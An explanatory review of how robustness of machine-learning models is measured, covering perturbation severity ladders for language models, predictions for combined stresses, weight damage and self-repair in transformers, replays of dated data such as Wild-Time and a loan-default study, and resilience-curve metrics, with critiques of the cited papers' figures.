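### A severity ladder for language models

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applied the design to language models. A language model generated altered versions of 100 school mathematics problems, using seven kinds of change at five levels each. Six kinds leave the answer unchanged: paraphrases, typing errors, new layouts, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so a tested model should point this out instead of giving a number. Automatic checks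 rejected about a fifth of the candidates, leaving 4,473 tests.

For most kinds of change, a test's level depends on how much the text actually changed. If the target was level 3 but the generator produced a level 2 change, the test counts as level 2. The horizontal axis therefore shows the actual amount of change, which is only a rough guide to difficulty.

| Model | Accuracy, original problems | Accuracy, last step | Points lost | Share kept |
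|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.98 | 0.65 | 33 | 66% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.94 | 0.46 | 48 | 49% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.41 | 48 | 46% |
| phi4-mini | 0.72 | 0.41 | 31 | 57% |

Phi4-mini ties for last place in accuracy at the last step. It ranks second in the share of accuracy kept and lost the fewest points, partly because it started with much lower accuracy than the others.

The last step also differs from the earlier ones in kind as well as degree. Each of the five levels of unanswerable problems has a different fault: missing information, fabricated evidence, a value that nobody can know yet, an invented entity and, in the last step, an impossible premise. The three larger models flagged only 7% to 8% of the problems with impossible premises and otherwise did the arithmetic as if nothing were wrong, while phi4-mini flagged 47%.

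This probably explains why phi4-mini did well. If it had also flagged only 8%, and impossible premises made up more than about a fifth of the last step, it would have kept a smaller share of its accuracy than gpt-4o-mini and come last. Its second place may therefore have little to do with tolerance of noise or distraction.

Golsefid attributes the sharp fall at the last step to the impossible premises, but they can't fully explain it. o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash answered the same tests and did almost equally badly on the impossible premises, yet o4-mini finished 19 points higher, so other tests in that step must account for the gap. Conflicting instructions are the most likely cause, because both models fell below 80% of their starting accuracy on the strongest of these, and gemini-2.5-flash did worse on this kind of test overall.

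Separate curves for each kind of stress are more useful than the averages, for example to a developer whose users type carelessly. Golsefid marks a collapse point, the first level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's starting accuracy. gpt-4o-mini reached it at the first level of irrelevant sentences and the third level of padding. phi4-mini reached it at the second level of typing errors. o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash did not reach it under any of these three kinds of stress.

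The collapse point makes less sense for unanswerable problems, because it compares a model's skill at flagging them with its skill at mathematics. The threshold is 0.78 for o4-mini and 0.58 for phi4-mini, so if both flagged 70% of the problems at a given level, only o4-mini would count as having collapsed. An unaltered set of unanswerable problems, or a fixed minimum, would be a fairer baseline. None of the four models is near today's frontier, so the study is better evidence about how to run such a test than about how current models perform.

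### Predicting the effect of two stresses together

To find out whether two stresses make each other worse, a tester needs a prediction of their joint effect, and there are two common ways to make one. Let $A_0$ be accuracy without stress, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ the accuracy under each stress alone. Adding the losses predicts

$$A_{\text{add}} = A_1 + A_2 - A_0,$$

while treating the stresses as independent in the multiplicative sense predicts

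$$A_{\text{mult}} = A_0 \cdot \frac{A_1}{A_0} \cdot \frac{A_2}{A_0} = \frac{A_1 A_2}{A_0}.$$

Suppose one stress alone leaves 90% of a model's performance and another alone leaves 80%. Adding the losses of 10 and 20 points predicts that 70% will remain under both. Multiplying 90% by 80% predicts 72%, because the second stress removes a fifth of what the first one left. If the observed figure is 60%, the stresses compound by either standard. If it is 71%, they compound only by the multiplicative standard, so the tester should choose a standard before seeing the result.

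Luo and colleagues used the multiplicative version, which they trace to a 1939 paper on mixtures of poisons. They paired the most extreme forms of patient behaviour. The table gives both predictions, calculated from the average accuracies of their five models. The average accuracy without stress was 78.8%.

| Patient behaviour | Predicted by adding | Predicted by multiplying | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
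| Invents symptoms and withholds facts | 46.6% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
| Invents symptoms and speaks incoherently | 58.8% | 58.2% | 40.9% |
| Invents symptoms and denies findings | 46.1% | 49.1% | 37.4% |
| Withholds facts and dominates the conversation | 60.7% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| Withholds facts and speaks incoherently | 71.3% | 71.0% | 69.2% |
| Withholds facts and denies findings | 58.6% | 59.9% | 60.0% |

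Accuracy was lower than either prediction for all three pairs that include invented symptoms, and close to or above the predictions for the other three. The most surprising case was incoherent speech. It did no harm on its own (average accuracy was 2 points higher than with cooperative patients), but it lowered accuracy by a further 16 points when the patient also invented symptoms, an effect that testing one stress at a time would have missed.

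One case suggests how the compounding works. The patient has a harmless form of vertigo that comes in short attacks when the head moves. All five models diagnosed it when the patient only withheld facts or only gave false information. When the patient did both, four of the five diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. The withheld facts would have exposed the false information. Other faults can compound in the same way if one disables the check that would have caught the other.

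The study used only 85 cases, and one language model played all the patients, so the exact ratios are uncertain. It also kept only cases that at least one of the models had solved with a cooperative patient, which may have raised $A_0$ a little. That bias can't explain the compounding, because a higher $A_0$ lowers both predictions and makes compounding harder to detect.

Corruptions can compound even more strongly in images. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained networks on six corruptions, one at a time, and tested them on 160 combinations. Accuracy was near its ceiling for each corruption alone, but ordinary networks rarely beat chance when five or six were combined. If each corruption had left 97% of performance and the effects had simply multiplied, 83% would have remained with all six.

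The most heavily corrupted images had probably lost much of their information, but this can't be the only reason for the low scores. Ordinary networks fell short of the ceiling on every pair of corruptions, including pairs that a program can undo exactly, such as inverted colours and a quarter turn. The networks scored well on single corruptions partly because they had trained on them, but they had not trained on the combinations. Mason and colleagues did better with a network that had a separate module to undo each corruption, but someone had to specify which corruptions were present.

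### How chance affects the prediction

Other studies find that combined stresses do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which covers models that take in several kinds of input, the loss from joint corruption was smaller than the sum of the separate losses by an average of 0.94 to 22.62 points, depending on the combination. The strongest single corruption accounted for most of the joint loss.

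Part of such a result can come from guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, accuracy rarely falls much below 25%, so a second stress has less room to do damage. If $c$ is the accuracy that guessing would give, one can apply the multiplicative rule only to the part above it:

$$A_{\text{floor}} = c + \frac{(A_1 - c)(A_2 - c)}{A_0 - c}.$$

In the example with 90% and 80%, which starts from perfect accuracy, a floor of 25% raises the prediction only from 72% to 73%. The correction matters more when the losses are large. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote test questions to resemble the English of learners with eight different first languages, then added typing errors. On MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, LLaMA-3-8B scored 69.2% on the original questions, 48.6% on average in learners'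 English and 50.1% with severe typing errors.

| Prediction for LLaMA-3-8B with both stresses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding the losses | 29.5% |
| Multiplying | 35.1% |
| Multiplying above a 25% floor | 38.4% |
| Observed | 42.2% |

The model did almost 13 points better than the sum predicted, and about 4 points better than predicted when the floor was included. Most of the apparent protection comes from the choice of prediction, though the two stresses may really overlap slightly, for instance if both cause errors on the same questions.

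The stronger ChatGPT-5.2 stayed far above the floor, and its published accuracies are almost exactly additive, with 65.5% predicted and 66.0% observed. The paper's text reports a much larger interaction for this model, which doesn't match those accuracies. On GSM8K, where models must produce a number and guessing rarely works, the average difference from the additive prediction was close to zero. On MT-Bench, which grades open conversation, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-3.2 did worse than the additive prediction, while Qwen2.5-7B did better. Whether two stresses compound therefore depends on the model and the task.

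The floor can be higher than random guessing, because a model may pick up clues from the question alone. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) removes the image to measure this floor for models that answer questions about images. Suppose a model scores 80% on clean images and 60% under each of two corruptions. The multiplicative prediction for both corruptions together is 45% with no floor and 47% with a floor of 25%, but 50% if the model scores 40% without the image.

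Accuracy that starts low has less room to fall, which also distorts tests of a single stress. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) compares the accuracy of 23 models on clean and corrupted videos. For 11 of its 12 corruptions, accuracy fell most on the most basic questions. According to the paper, this doesn't mean that basic questions are the most sensitive to corruption, because accuracy on the hardest questions was lower to begin with.

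### Damage inside the model

Testers can use the same dose-response design for changes to the model itself rather than its input. A flipped bit in memory or a failed chip damages the model by accident. Engineers also alter models on purpose to save memory and power, by pruning, which removes weights or whole units, or by reducing precision, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The dose can be the share of units removed or the number of bits cut from each weight.

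In *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020) removed increasing numbers of units from small image classifiers. A classifier for handwritten digits, with a single layer of 400 hidden units, lost only about 10% of its performance when they removed 80% of the units, but it broke down sharply beyond about 90%. VGG-11, a convolutional network for small photographs, could lose about 60% of the units in any layer before a similar breakdown.

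A long plateau followed by a sharp drop is hard to summarise in one number. Two networks might score the same at 50% damage even though one is about to fail and the other could lose another third of its units. The plateau also needs a baseline. Removing 80% of the units leaves 80, so training a new network from scratch with only 80 hidden units would show how well a network of that size can perform. If it scored as well as the damaged network, the plateau would mostly be due to the original network being much larger than the task required.

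Small random changes to the weights do little harm, and Raghavan and colleagues give a geometric reason. Write the change to the weights as a vector $u$, and let $J$ contain the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. For a small change, the squared change in the output is approximately

$$\lVert J u \rVert^2 = u^\top J^\top J\, u = \sum_i c_i^2 \lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ and $c_i$ is the size of the change along the $i$-th eigenvector. Each eigenvalue measures how sensitive the output is to changes in one direction. In the trained networks, fewer than one direction in a thousand was sensitive by the paper's threshold, so a random change mostly misses them. Raghavan and colleagues tried 1,000 random directions on a digit classifier with 98% accuracy, and it stayed between 97.2% and 97.6%. VGG-11 started at 91% and stayed between 88%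 and 91%.

The formula also supplies a rough baseline for reduced precision. Suppose the values that the hardware can store are evenly spaced, $\Delta$ apart, and the rounding errors are independent and average zero. Each error then has a variance of $\Delta^2/12$, so the expected squared change in the output is

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\sum_i \lambda_i.$$

Removing one bit doubles $\Delta$ and should quadruple this quantity. If a real model's output changes much faster than that, the errors are no longer small or no longer independent, and results at higher precision can't be used to predict results at lower precision.

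A single memory fault can change a weight slightly or enormously. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Suppose a classifier keeps its 90% accuracy after 15 of the 16 possible flips and drops to 10% after the other one. Its average accuracy is 85%, which suggests a small loss, although no single flip caused one. Tests of random faults should therefore report how often the model fails completely as well as the average loss.

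Pruning results are a poor substitute for damage tests. Engineers usually prune the parts that matter least and often retrain the model afterwards, whereas a chip fault can hit any part of the model and involves no retraining. A model that loses no performance when an engineer prunes half its weights could still fail if a fault removed a random half.

Training a damaged network is a form of recovery, and it can take less compute than starting again. Raghavan and colleagues removed 30 filters and 1,000 units from a VGG network in small steps while an algorithm adjusted the surviving weights. Accuracy held up with these adjustments but collapsed when they removed the same parts without them. Because the damage is the same in both cases, the difference in accuracy measures the benefit of the adjustment.

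### Self-repair in a frozen model

A model can also compensate for damage without any change to its weights, which researchers call self-repair. Most language models are transformers, in which each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. If a tester removes one component, the later ones receive a different total, and their outputs sometimes change in ways that make up for part of the loss.

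Measuring it requires a prediction of what would have happened without compensation. Let $\ell$ be the score that the model gives to the correct next word. Part of this score comes straight from the component's own output, and this part is the component's direct effect, $d$. If nothing else responded, removing the component would lower the score by $d$. If the observed score after removal is $\ell'$, then

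$$\text{compensation} = d - (\ell - \ell').$$

In an invented example, a model scores 5.0 and one component's direct effect is 2.0, so the predicted score after removing it is 3.0. The observed score is 4.2. The model has lost only 0.8, and compensation accounts for the other 1.2, or 60% of the predicted loss.

The result is a net figure. Later components may also have relied on the removed one for information, so the loss can exceed the direct effect and make the compensation negative. A positive figure doesn't prove that another component has taken over its function. Transformers rescale the running total before using it, so removing a large output can enlarge everything that remains, and this alone may restore some of the correct word's score.

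The measured loss also depends on how the component is removed. A tester can replace its output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its output on some other input. Suppose a component adds 1.5 to the score on every input and a further 0.5 on this one. Replacing its output with zero should lower the score by 2.0, while replacing it with the average should lower the score by only about 0.5. Using zero may also give later components a total unlike any in training, and part of the observed loss could come from how they respond to it.

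The best replacement for a component's output depends on the purpose of the test. Zero is realistic for simulating a hardware fault that silences part of a chip, even though it gives the rest of the model unusual input. For measuring what the component contributes to a particular answer, its average output or its output on another input is usually better, because either one removes the information specific to the original input while keeping the output typical.

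Self-repair also makes the effect of combined damage harder to predict. Suppose removing the component in the example lowers performance by 0.8 because a backup takes over, and removing the backup alone has no effect because it is normally idle. Adding the two losses gives a predicted loss of 0.8 for removing both, but if the backup supplied all of the compensation, the actual loss is 2.0. Removing components one at a time can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is to a fault that hits several at once.

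## Replaying dated data in order of time

With an archive of dated records, a researcher can train a model on data up to some date and test it on each later period, as if an organisation had released it on that date and kept using it. This tests the model on changes that really happened, whereas a laboratory test covers only changes that somebody thought of.

### A matrix of training and test dates

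Repeating this for many training dates fills a matrix. Let $A(t, \tau)$ be the accuracy, on data from period $\tau$, of a model trained on data up to period $t$. An invented example has three of each:

| Accuracy (%) | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained up to 2021 | 90 | 92 | 78 |
| Trained up to 2022 | 89 | 95 | 82 |
| Trained up to 2023 | 88 | 94 | 85 |

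A row follows one frozen model through time. A column keeps the test data fixed and varies the training date, so it shows how hard that year's data were. All three models do well on 2022, which was evidently an easy year. On 2023, the oldest model scores 78%, down from 90% at release, but the newest model scores only 85%. Harder data therefore account for 5 points of the 12-point drop, and old training data for the other 7.

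Each diagonal entry comes from held-out examples from the latest training period. *Drift Happens* (2026) trains each model on everything up to its cutoff, as an organisation would if it retrained on all its past data. Training each model on a single period instead separates the periods cleanly but leaves each model with less data.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) give a real example of an easy year in their paper on *dashi*, a software library that builds such matrices. They used 2.57 million emergency calls made in the Valencian region of Spain between 2014 and 2025, and trained models to predict from the dispatcher's notes whether a life was in immediate danger. The models scored highest on calls from 2020, whichever years they had trained on, probably because the COVID-19 lockdown removed many injuries and routine emergencies and left a more uniform set of calls. Someone following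 a single model from 2019 would have seen its score rise in 2020 and could have mistaken this for an improvement in the model.

Wrong labels in the training data can also produce a weak row in the matrix. In a simulation of 96,000 pregnancies, Fernández-Narro and colleagues gave many patients the wrong diagnosis in the first two years of records. Models trained on those years did badly on the later, correctly labelled ones. In the matrix this looks like ageing, but the models were poor from the start because they had learned from wrong labels. The cause was visible only in the records, where many patients diagnosed with diabetes had low blood sugar.

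### Wild-Time

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is the benchmark that did most to spread this design. Its six tasks are to predict the gender of American high-school students from yearbook portraits, land use from satellite images, death in hospital, readmission within 15 days, the topic of a news headline, and the subject of a research paper from its title. The table gives results for standard training. The last column gives results for a reference model retrained on examples from all periods and tested only on the later years.

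| Task | Old model, training years | Old model, later years | Reference, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| News headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Paper titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

(The scores are accuracies in percent, except for death in hospital, where the measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.)

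The reference recovers most of the loss in five of the six tasks, so the old training data were the main cause. Yao and colleagues say that the comparison confirms this for every task, but on readmission the reference did 4 points worse than the old model, so the comparison can't explain why the old model lost nearly 12 points.

None of the 13 training methods tested was consistently more robust than standard training. For instance, continuing to train on each new period raised accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. These results apply to the methods and fairly small networks of 2022.

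The paper also reports an average drop of 20%. The standard-training scores above fall by 11.5 points on average, or about 15% of their starting values. Both averages overstate how fast models usually decay, because Yao and colleagues selected for large drops. They included a dataset only if it showed a substantial drop, and they left out a rainfall dataset on which the old model scored 46.1% and the reference 47.6%. For each dataset, they also tried a range of dates for dividing past from future and kept the one with the largest drop. These choices are reasonable for building a hard test of new methods.

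### Measuring an old model against a new one

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, turned the comparison with a retrained reference into a set of measures. The basic one is the transfer ratio,

$$g(t, \tau) = \frac{A(t, \tau)}{A(\tau, \tau)},$$

which divides the old model's accuracy in period $\tau$ by that of a model trained for that period. If the old model does better than the reference, they set the ratio to 1.

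The Temporal Adaptation Score compares averages over the next $n$ periods:

$$\text{TAS}_t = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A(t, t+k)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A(t+k, t+k)}.$$

The Stability Horizon is meant to give the time for which a model stays usable. For a chosen threshold $\delta$,

$$\text{SH}_\delta(t) = \max\{h \ge 0 : g(t, t+h) \ge \delta\}.$$

The Drift Horizon is the time until changes in accuracy add up to a chosen limit $\lambda$. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, one computes

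$$S_h = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{h-1} + |A(t, t+h) - A(t, t)| - \epsilon\bigr),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for noise, and takes the first $h$ at which $S_h$ exceeds $\lambda$.

An invented model that scores 90% at release shows how they work.

| Year after release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model (%) | 88 | 82 | 70 | 81 | 76 | 64 |
| Retrained reference (%) | 90 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 78 |
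| Transfer ratio | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The Temporal Adaptation Score is 0.89. With $\delta = 0.9$, the Stability Horizon is 5 years, because year 5 is the last year with a ratio of at least 0.9 (0.905 before rounding). But the ratio had already fallen below 0.9 in year 3. An owner deciding when to retrain needs the last year before the first failure, which here is year 2. The two values agree only if the ratio stays below $\delta$ after first falling below it.

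With $\lambda = 0.15$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the Drift Horizon is 3 years. This measure compares the model with its own score at release, not with the retrained reference, so harder data count against the model again. A model that matched the reference every year would still reach the limit in year 6. The absolute value also makes improvement count as drift, so a model that rose from 50% to 60% and stayed there would reach the limit in year 2. Iovine and colleagues describe the horizon as the point where a drop becomes statistically significant, but $\lambda$ is a number that the user picks, and it doesn't depend on the size of the test set.

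### Harder portraits or too few of them

The best argument for the Temporal Adaptation Score comes from the yearbook portraits. In the results for around 1970, one model scored 99% on portraits from its training period and 77% on those from the following years, but its Temporal Adaptation Score was about 90%. Dividing 77% by 0.9 gives an average reference of about 86%, so roughly 13 of the 22 points lost were due to harder portraits and 9 to the model's age. Iovine and colleagues support this with a map of the image features, in which male and female portraits form separate clusters in 1955–1964 and increasingly overlap in later decades.

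The split depends on the reference, which they describe as the best performance achievable in each period. The reference probably falls short of that. The dataset has about 400 portraits a year, so the reference had few recent examples to train on, and its 86% could reflect a shortage of data as much as difficult portraits. Yao and colleagues' reference, which trained on portraits from all decades, reached 94.6% on those after 1970. By that measure, harder portraits explain only 3.4 of the 18.5 points that their old model lost. The two studies used different models and test years, so their figures needn't agree, but the gap between 86% and 94.6% is large enough that the cause of most of the drop around 1970 remains uncertain.

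### The measures on satellite images

Iovine and colleagues also computed all the measures for six methods on satellite images, with $\delta = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.15$. Later accuracy is the average accuracy over the years after training.

| Method | Accuracy in training year | Later accuracy | Temporal Adaptation Score | Stability Horizon (years) | Drift Horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
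| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Standard training | 31.9% | 25.7% | 74.6% | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| CORAL | 30.9% | 24.8% | 74.2% | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| MoCo | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| A-GEM | 16.2% | 6.9% | 42.9% | 1.7 | 6.3 |

Fine-tuning continues training on each new year's images. Synaptic Intelligence does the same but resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier years. Synaptic Intelligence had a higher Temporal Adaptation Score, 80.1% to 75.9%, but fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on later images, 27.1% to 26.8%.

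This can happen because each method's later accuracy is divided by its own reference, which is its accuracy in its training years. A method can therefore raise its score by learning new data badly. Synaptic Intelligence was less accurate than fine-tuning in those years, and the figures imply average references of about 33.5% and 35.7%. If both methods had a reference of 35.7%, Synaptic Intelligence would score 75.1%, just behind fine-tuning.

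The table is ordered by later accuracy. The Temporal Adaptation Score gives the same order except for the top two methods, where it would mislead someone choosing between them. Their difference of 0.3 points in accuracy may well be noise, but then the two methods are about equal and a 4-point lead in the score is still wrong. A shared reference, such as the best newly trained model for each year, would prevent this. Yao and colleagues drew a similar reference line in their graphs, showing the best score that any of their methods reached on data from its own training period.

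The threshold is also low. With $\delta = 0.6$, a model counts as stable while it keeps 60% of its reference's accuracy, which for fine-tuning is about 21%. A model could therefore have a Stability Horizon of five years and still be too inaccurate for most users.

The Drift Horizons are all between 6.0 and 6.7 years, which Iovine and colleagues read as a common limit beyond which adaptation stops working. The ten values behind fine-tuning's average point to another explanation:

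$$2,\ 7,\ 7,\ 7,\ 6,\ 7,\ 7,\ 7,\ 7,\ 7.$$

They could follow each model for only six years, and they entered 7 if it hadn't reached the limit by then. Eight of the ten values therefore mean only "more than six years", and just the 2 and the 6 record drift. If the window had been ten years long, with 11 as the code and no more models reaching the limit, the average would have been 9.6 years instead of 6.4. The near-identical horizons may just reflect the length of the window. A-GEM's horizon of 6.3 years fits this reading, since it is hardly shorter than fine-tuning's even though A-GEM's later accuracy was only 6.9%. Reporting that two of ten models drifted within six years would be more accurate than reporting an average. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients outlive a trial, and they use survival analysis, which treats such cases as incomplete observations.

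### When the old model beats the new one

Setting every ratio above 1 back to 1 simplifies the scale but discards evidence about the reference. On the readmission task, the old model scored 61.3% and the retrained reference scored 57.2%, a ratio of 1.07. Clipping that ratio to 1 would hide the fact that retraining made performance worse.

Clipping also biases averages. Suppose an old model is as good as its reference, but because the test sets are small, the measured ratio is 1.1 in half the periods and 0.9 in the other half. The average ratio is 1, but clipping the ratio at 1 in each period lowers the average to 0.95, which wrongly suggests that the old model performs worse than its reference.

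Work on language models shows what an unclipped measure can reveal. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, assembled 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024, and trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on them in order. They scored the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the text that actually follows. If $E_{i,j}$ is the logarithm of the perplexity in month $j$ of a model trained up to month $i$, and $E^*_j$ is the same for a reference trained on all the months together, the measure is

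$$R_{i,j} = E_{i,j} - E^*_j.$$

They call this regret, and a negative value shows that the model did better than the reference.

One set of models was trained from scratch about every two years on the data available at the time. On general web pages from later months, these models' regret averaged 0.163, which corresponds to a perplexity about 18% higher than the reference's. On the documentation of PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library, it was 0.196, or about 22% higher. But on answers from a mathematics forum, regret was −0.022, meaning the models predicted later answers slightly better than the reference did, despite having older data and less training in total.

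Li and colleagues report that web collections from before 2016 were the most useful for mathematics. A reference model that spread its training over all the months saw proportionally less of this data. The newest data are therefore not always the best to train on, even for a test that is newer still. A web page's collection date can also differ from the date of its contents, since new collections still hold old pages. On Wikipedia text, accuracy for a given month sometimes peaked in models trained on collections from years later. In both cases the retrained reference is a useful comparison but not an upper limit, so a measure should be able to show when something outperforms it.

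### Reliability as a path, with a price on repairs

The measures so far cover how long a model lasts without maintenance, but an owner can also choose a schedule for maintaining it. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested such schedules by replaying 1.35 million loans granted between 2007 and 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. They trained the first model on loans from before 2010 and then used it to predict defaults for each year from 2010 to 2018.

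They describe reliability in year $t$ by two numbers. $A_t$ is the AUC, here the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. $C_t$ is the calibration error, the average distance between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the average yearly movement of the pair over $T$ years:

$$V = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\bigl(|A_t - A_{t-1}| + |C_t - C_{t-1}|\bigr).$$

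Retraining costs 5 units. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities but doesn't change the ranking of borrowers, costs 1. Under the triggered policy, the lender intervenes only when a year's loans differ enough from recent ones. It recalibrates if this drift is moderate and the calibration error is high, and retrains if the drift is severe.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Reported cost |
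|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.0321 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.0422 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.0309 | 45 |
| Triggered updates | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.0286 | 12 |

Rahman and Tabassum conclude that selective updates can give a steadier model than yearly retraining at 73% lower cost. The saving is real, but the actions they list, one retraining and two recalibrations, add up to 7 units at the costs they assign, not 12. The missing 5 may be the initial training, but then the totals for the other policies should include it too. At 7 units the saving would be 84%.

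The claim about steadiness is much weaker. Rahman and Tabassum chose the trigger levels by trying 69 settings on the same nine years they used to compare the policies, then picking the one with the lowest volatility within a budget. Yearly retraining had no such tuning. The 95% intervals for volatility also overlap almost completely, at 0.026 to 0.069 for triggered updates and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. Even those intervals are doubtful, because the one for the model without updates runs from 0.033 to 0.078, which excludes the observed value of 0.0321. Rahman and Tabassum computed them by drawing years at random with replacement, which puts distant years side by side and inflates the jumps from one year to the next. They call the exercise exploratory, which seems right.

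Volatility may not be worth minimising, because it counts improvements as well as losses, and a model that is equally bad every year scores a perfect zero. When Rahman and Tabassum counted only the years in which reliability got worse, yearly retraining scored 0.0138 and the triggered policy 0.0166, where lower is better. Yearly retraining also predicted better, with an AUC of 0.661 against 0.641. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the triggered policy's lead over chance was about an eighth smaller. A lender might accept that to avoid eight retrainings, but the decision depends on what a misjudged loan costs, and the study priced only maintenance.

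### What the past cannot show

A replay is fair only if the model gets no information from the future, which can be hard to ensure. Li and colleagues left out a standard filter for page quality because it had learned from pages of every month, and they tuned their training settings on only the first ten months. Fernández-Narro and colleagues used a language model from 2023 to turn emergency notes from as early as 2014 into numbers. A model "trained in 2014" then benefits from text written after 2014, which could make its performance seem to decline more slowly than that of a real 2014 model. The loan study leaks future information more subtly, by assuming that the lender knows at the end of each year which of that year's loans will default, when many borrowers are still repaying.

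A replay also tests a model only on the one sequence of events that happened. The loan study's test years, 2010 to 2018, fall within a single American economic expansion, so its replay contains no recession, the event a lender would most want to test. The nine yearly scores all come from that expansion, so they are not independent and amount to something closer to one observation than nine.

The records also stay the same whatever the model predicts. All four loan policies faced identical borrowers, because the loans had already been granted. A lender using one of these models would have refused the applicants the model rated as riskiest. Their defaults would then be missing from the next year's training data, and a retrained model might gradually lose the ability to recognise such people. A policy that retrains every year could therefore look safe on old data and still go wrong in use. The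 replay also can't score a model on applicants whom the original lender turned away, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

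## Measuring resistance and recovery on a performance curve

The yearly scores from a replay, or the daily scores of a deployed model, form a performance curve. Engineers usually compare these curves by reducing each one to a few numbers, and most of these measures come from research on power grids, water systems and hospitals after disasters. *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021) reviewed 273 publications that draw such curves and found no agreement on the best measure. The publications also define terms differently. Some use "robustness" for the lowest score and others for the size of the drop, while "rapidity" can mean a length of time or a slope.

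### Seven measures from one curve

Suppose an invented classifier scores 90% on day 0, and then stress begins.

| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 58 | 66 | 74 | 80 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

Let $A(t)$ be the accuracy on day $t$ and $B(t)$ the baseline, which here stays at 90%. The stress begins at $t_0 = 0$, accuracy reaches its lowest value $A_{\min}$ on day $t_{\min}$, and observation ends on day $T = 10$. The recovery day $t_r$ is the first day after the low point on which accuracy reaches a chosen target and then stays at or above it. The target here is 81%, nine tenths of the baseline, and the minimum acceptable accuracy $\theta$ is 75%.

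| Measure | Formula | Example | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | $A_{\min} = \min_t A(t)$ | 50% | Mainly resistance |
| Time to the lowest score | $t_{\min} - t_0$ | 3 days | Mainly resistance |
| Time to recover | $t_r - t_{\min}$ | 5 days | Recovery |
| Level regained | $A(T) / A(t_0)$ | 93% | Both |
| Share of the loss regained | $\dfrac{A(T) - A_{\min}}{A(t_0) - A_{\min}}$ | 85% | Recovery |
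| Time below a threshold | number of days with $A(t) < \theta$ | 5 days | Both |
| Area lost | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(B(t) - A(t)\bigr)$ | 180 point-days | Both |

The lowest score depends on recovery as well as resistance, because a system that starts to recover early falls less far. The time to recover depends heavily on the target. If the target were the full 90%, the classifier would not recover within the ten days. Poulin and Kane note that one remedy is to set a lower target, such as 95% of normal ridership in a study of public transport. The equivalent here is 85.5%, which the classifier also doesn't reach, so its recovery time should be reported as "not within ten days".

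A model can score well on the level regained just by not falling far. A model that drops from 90% to 80% and stays there scores 89%, and so does one that drops to 50% and climbs back to 80%. The share of the loss regained separates them, at 0% for the first and 75% for the second. However, for the same final performance, the share is higher after a deeper fall. If the classifier in the table had dropped to 30% instead of 50% and still finished at 84%, its share would have been 90% instead of 85%. The share is also unreliable for very resistant models. One that dips from 90% to 89% and ends at 89.5% has regained only half its loss, although the whole movement may be noise.

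### Equal areas, different dips

The area lost combines how far a model's performance drops with how long it stays low. A 40-point loss for one day gives an area of 40 point-days, and so does a 4-point loss for ten days. If the model handles 1,000 cases a day and every error does the same harm, the two losses are equally bad, since each causes 400 extra errors. But if staff can catch and correct up to 100 extra errors a day, they would catch all of them during the ten-day loss and miss 300 during the one-day loss.

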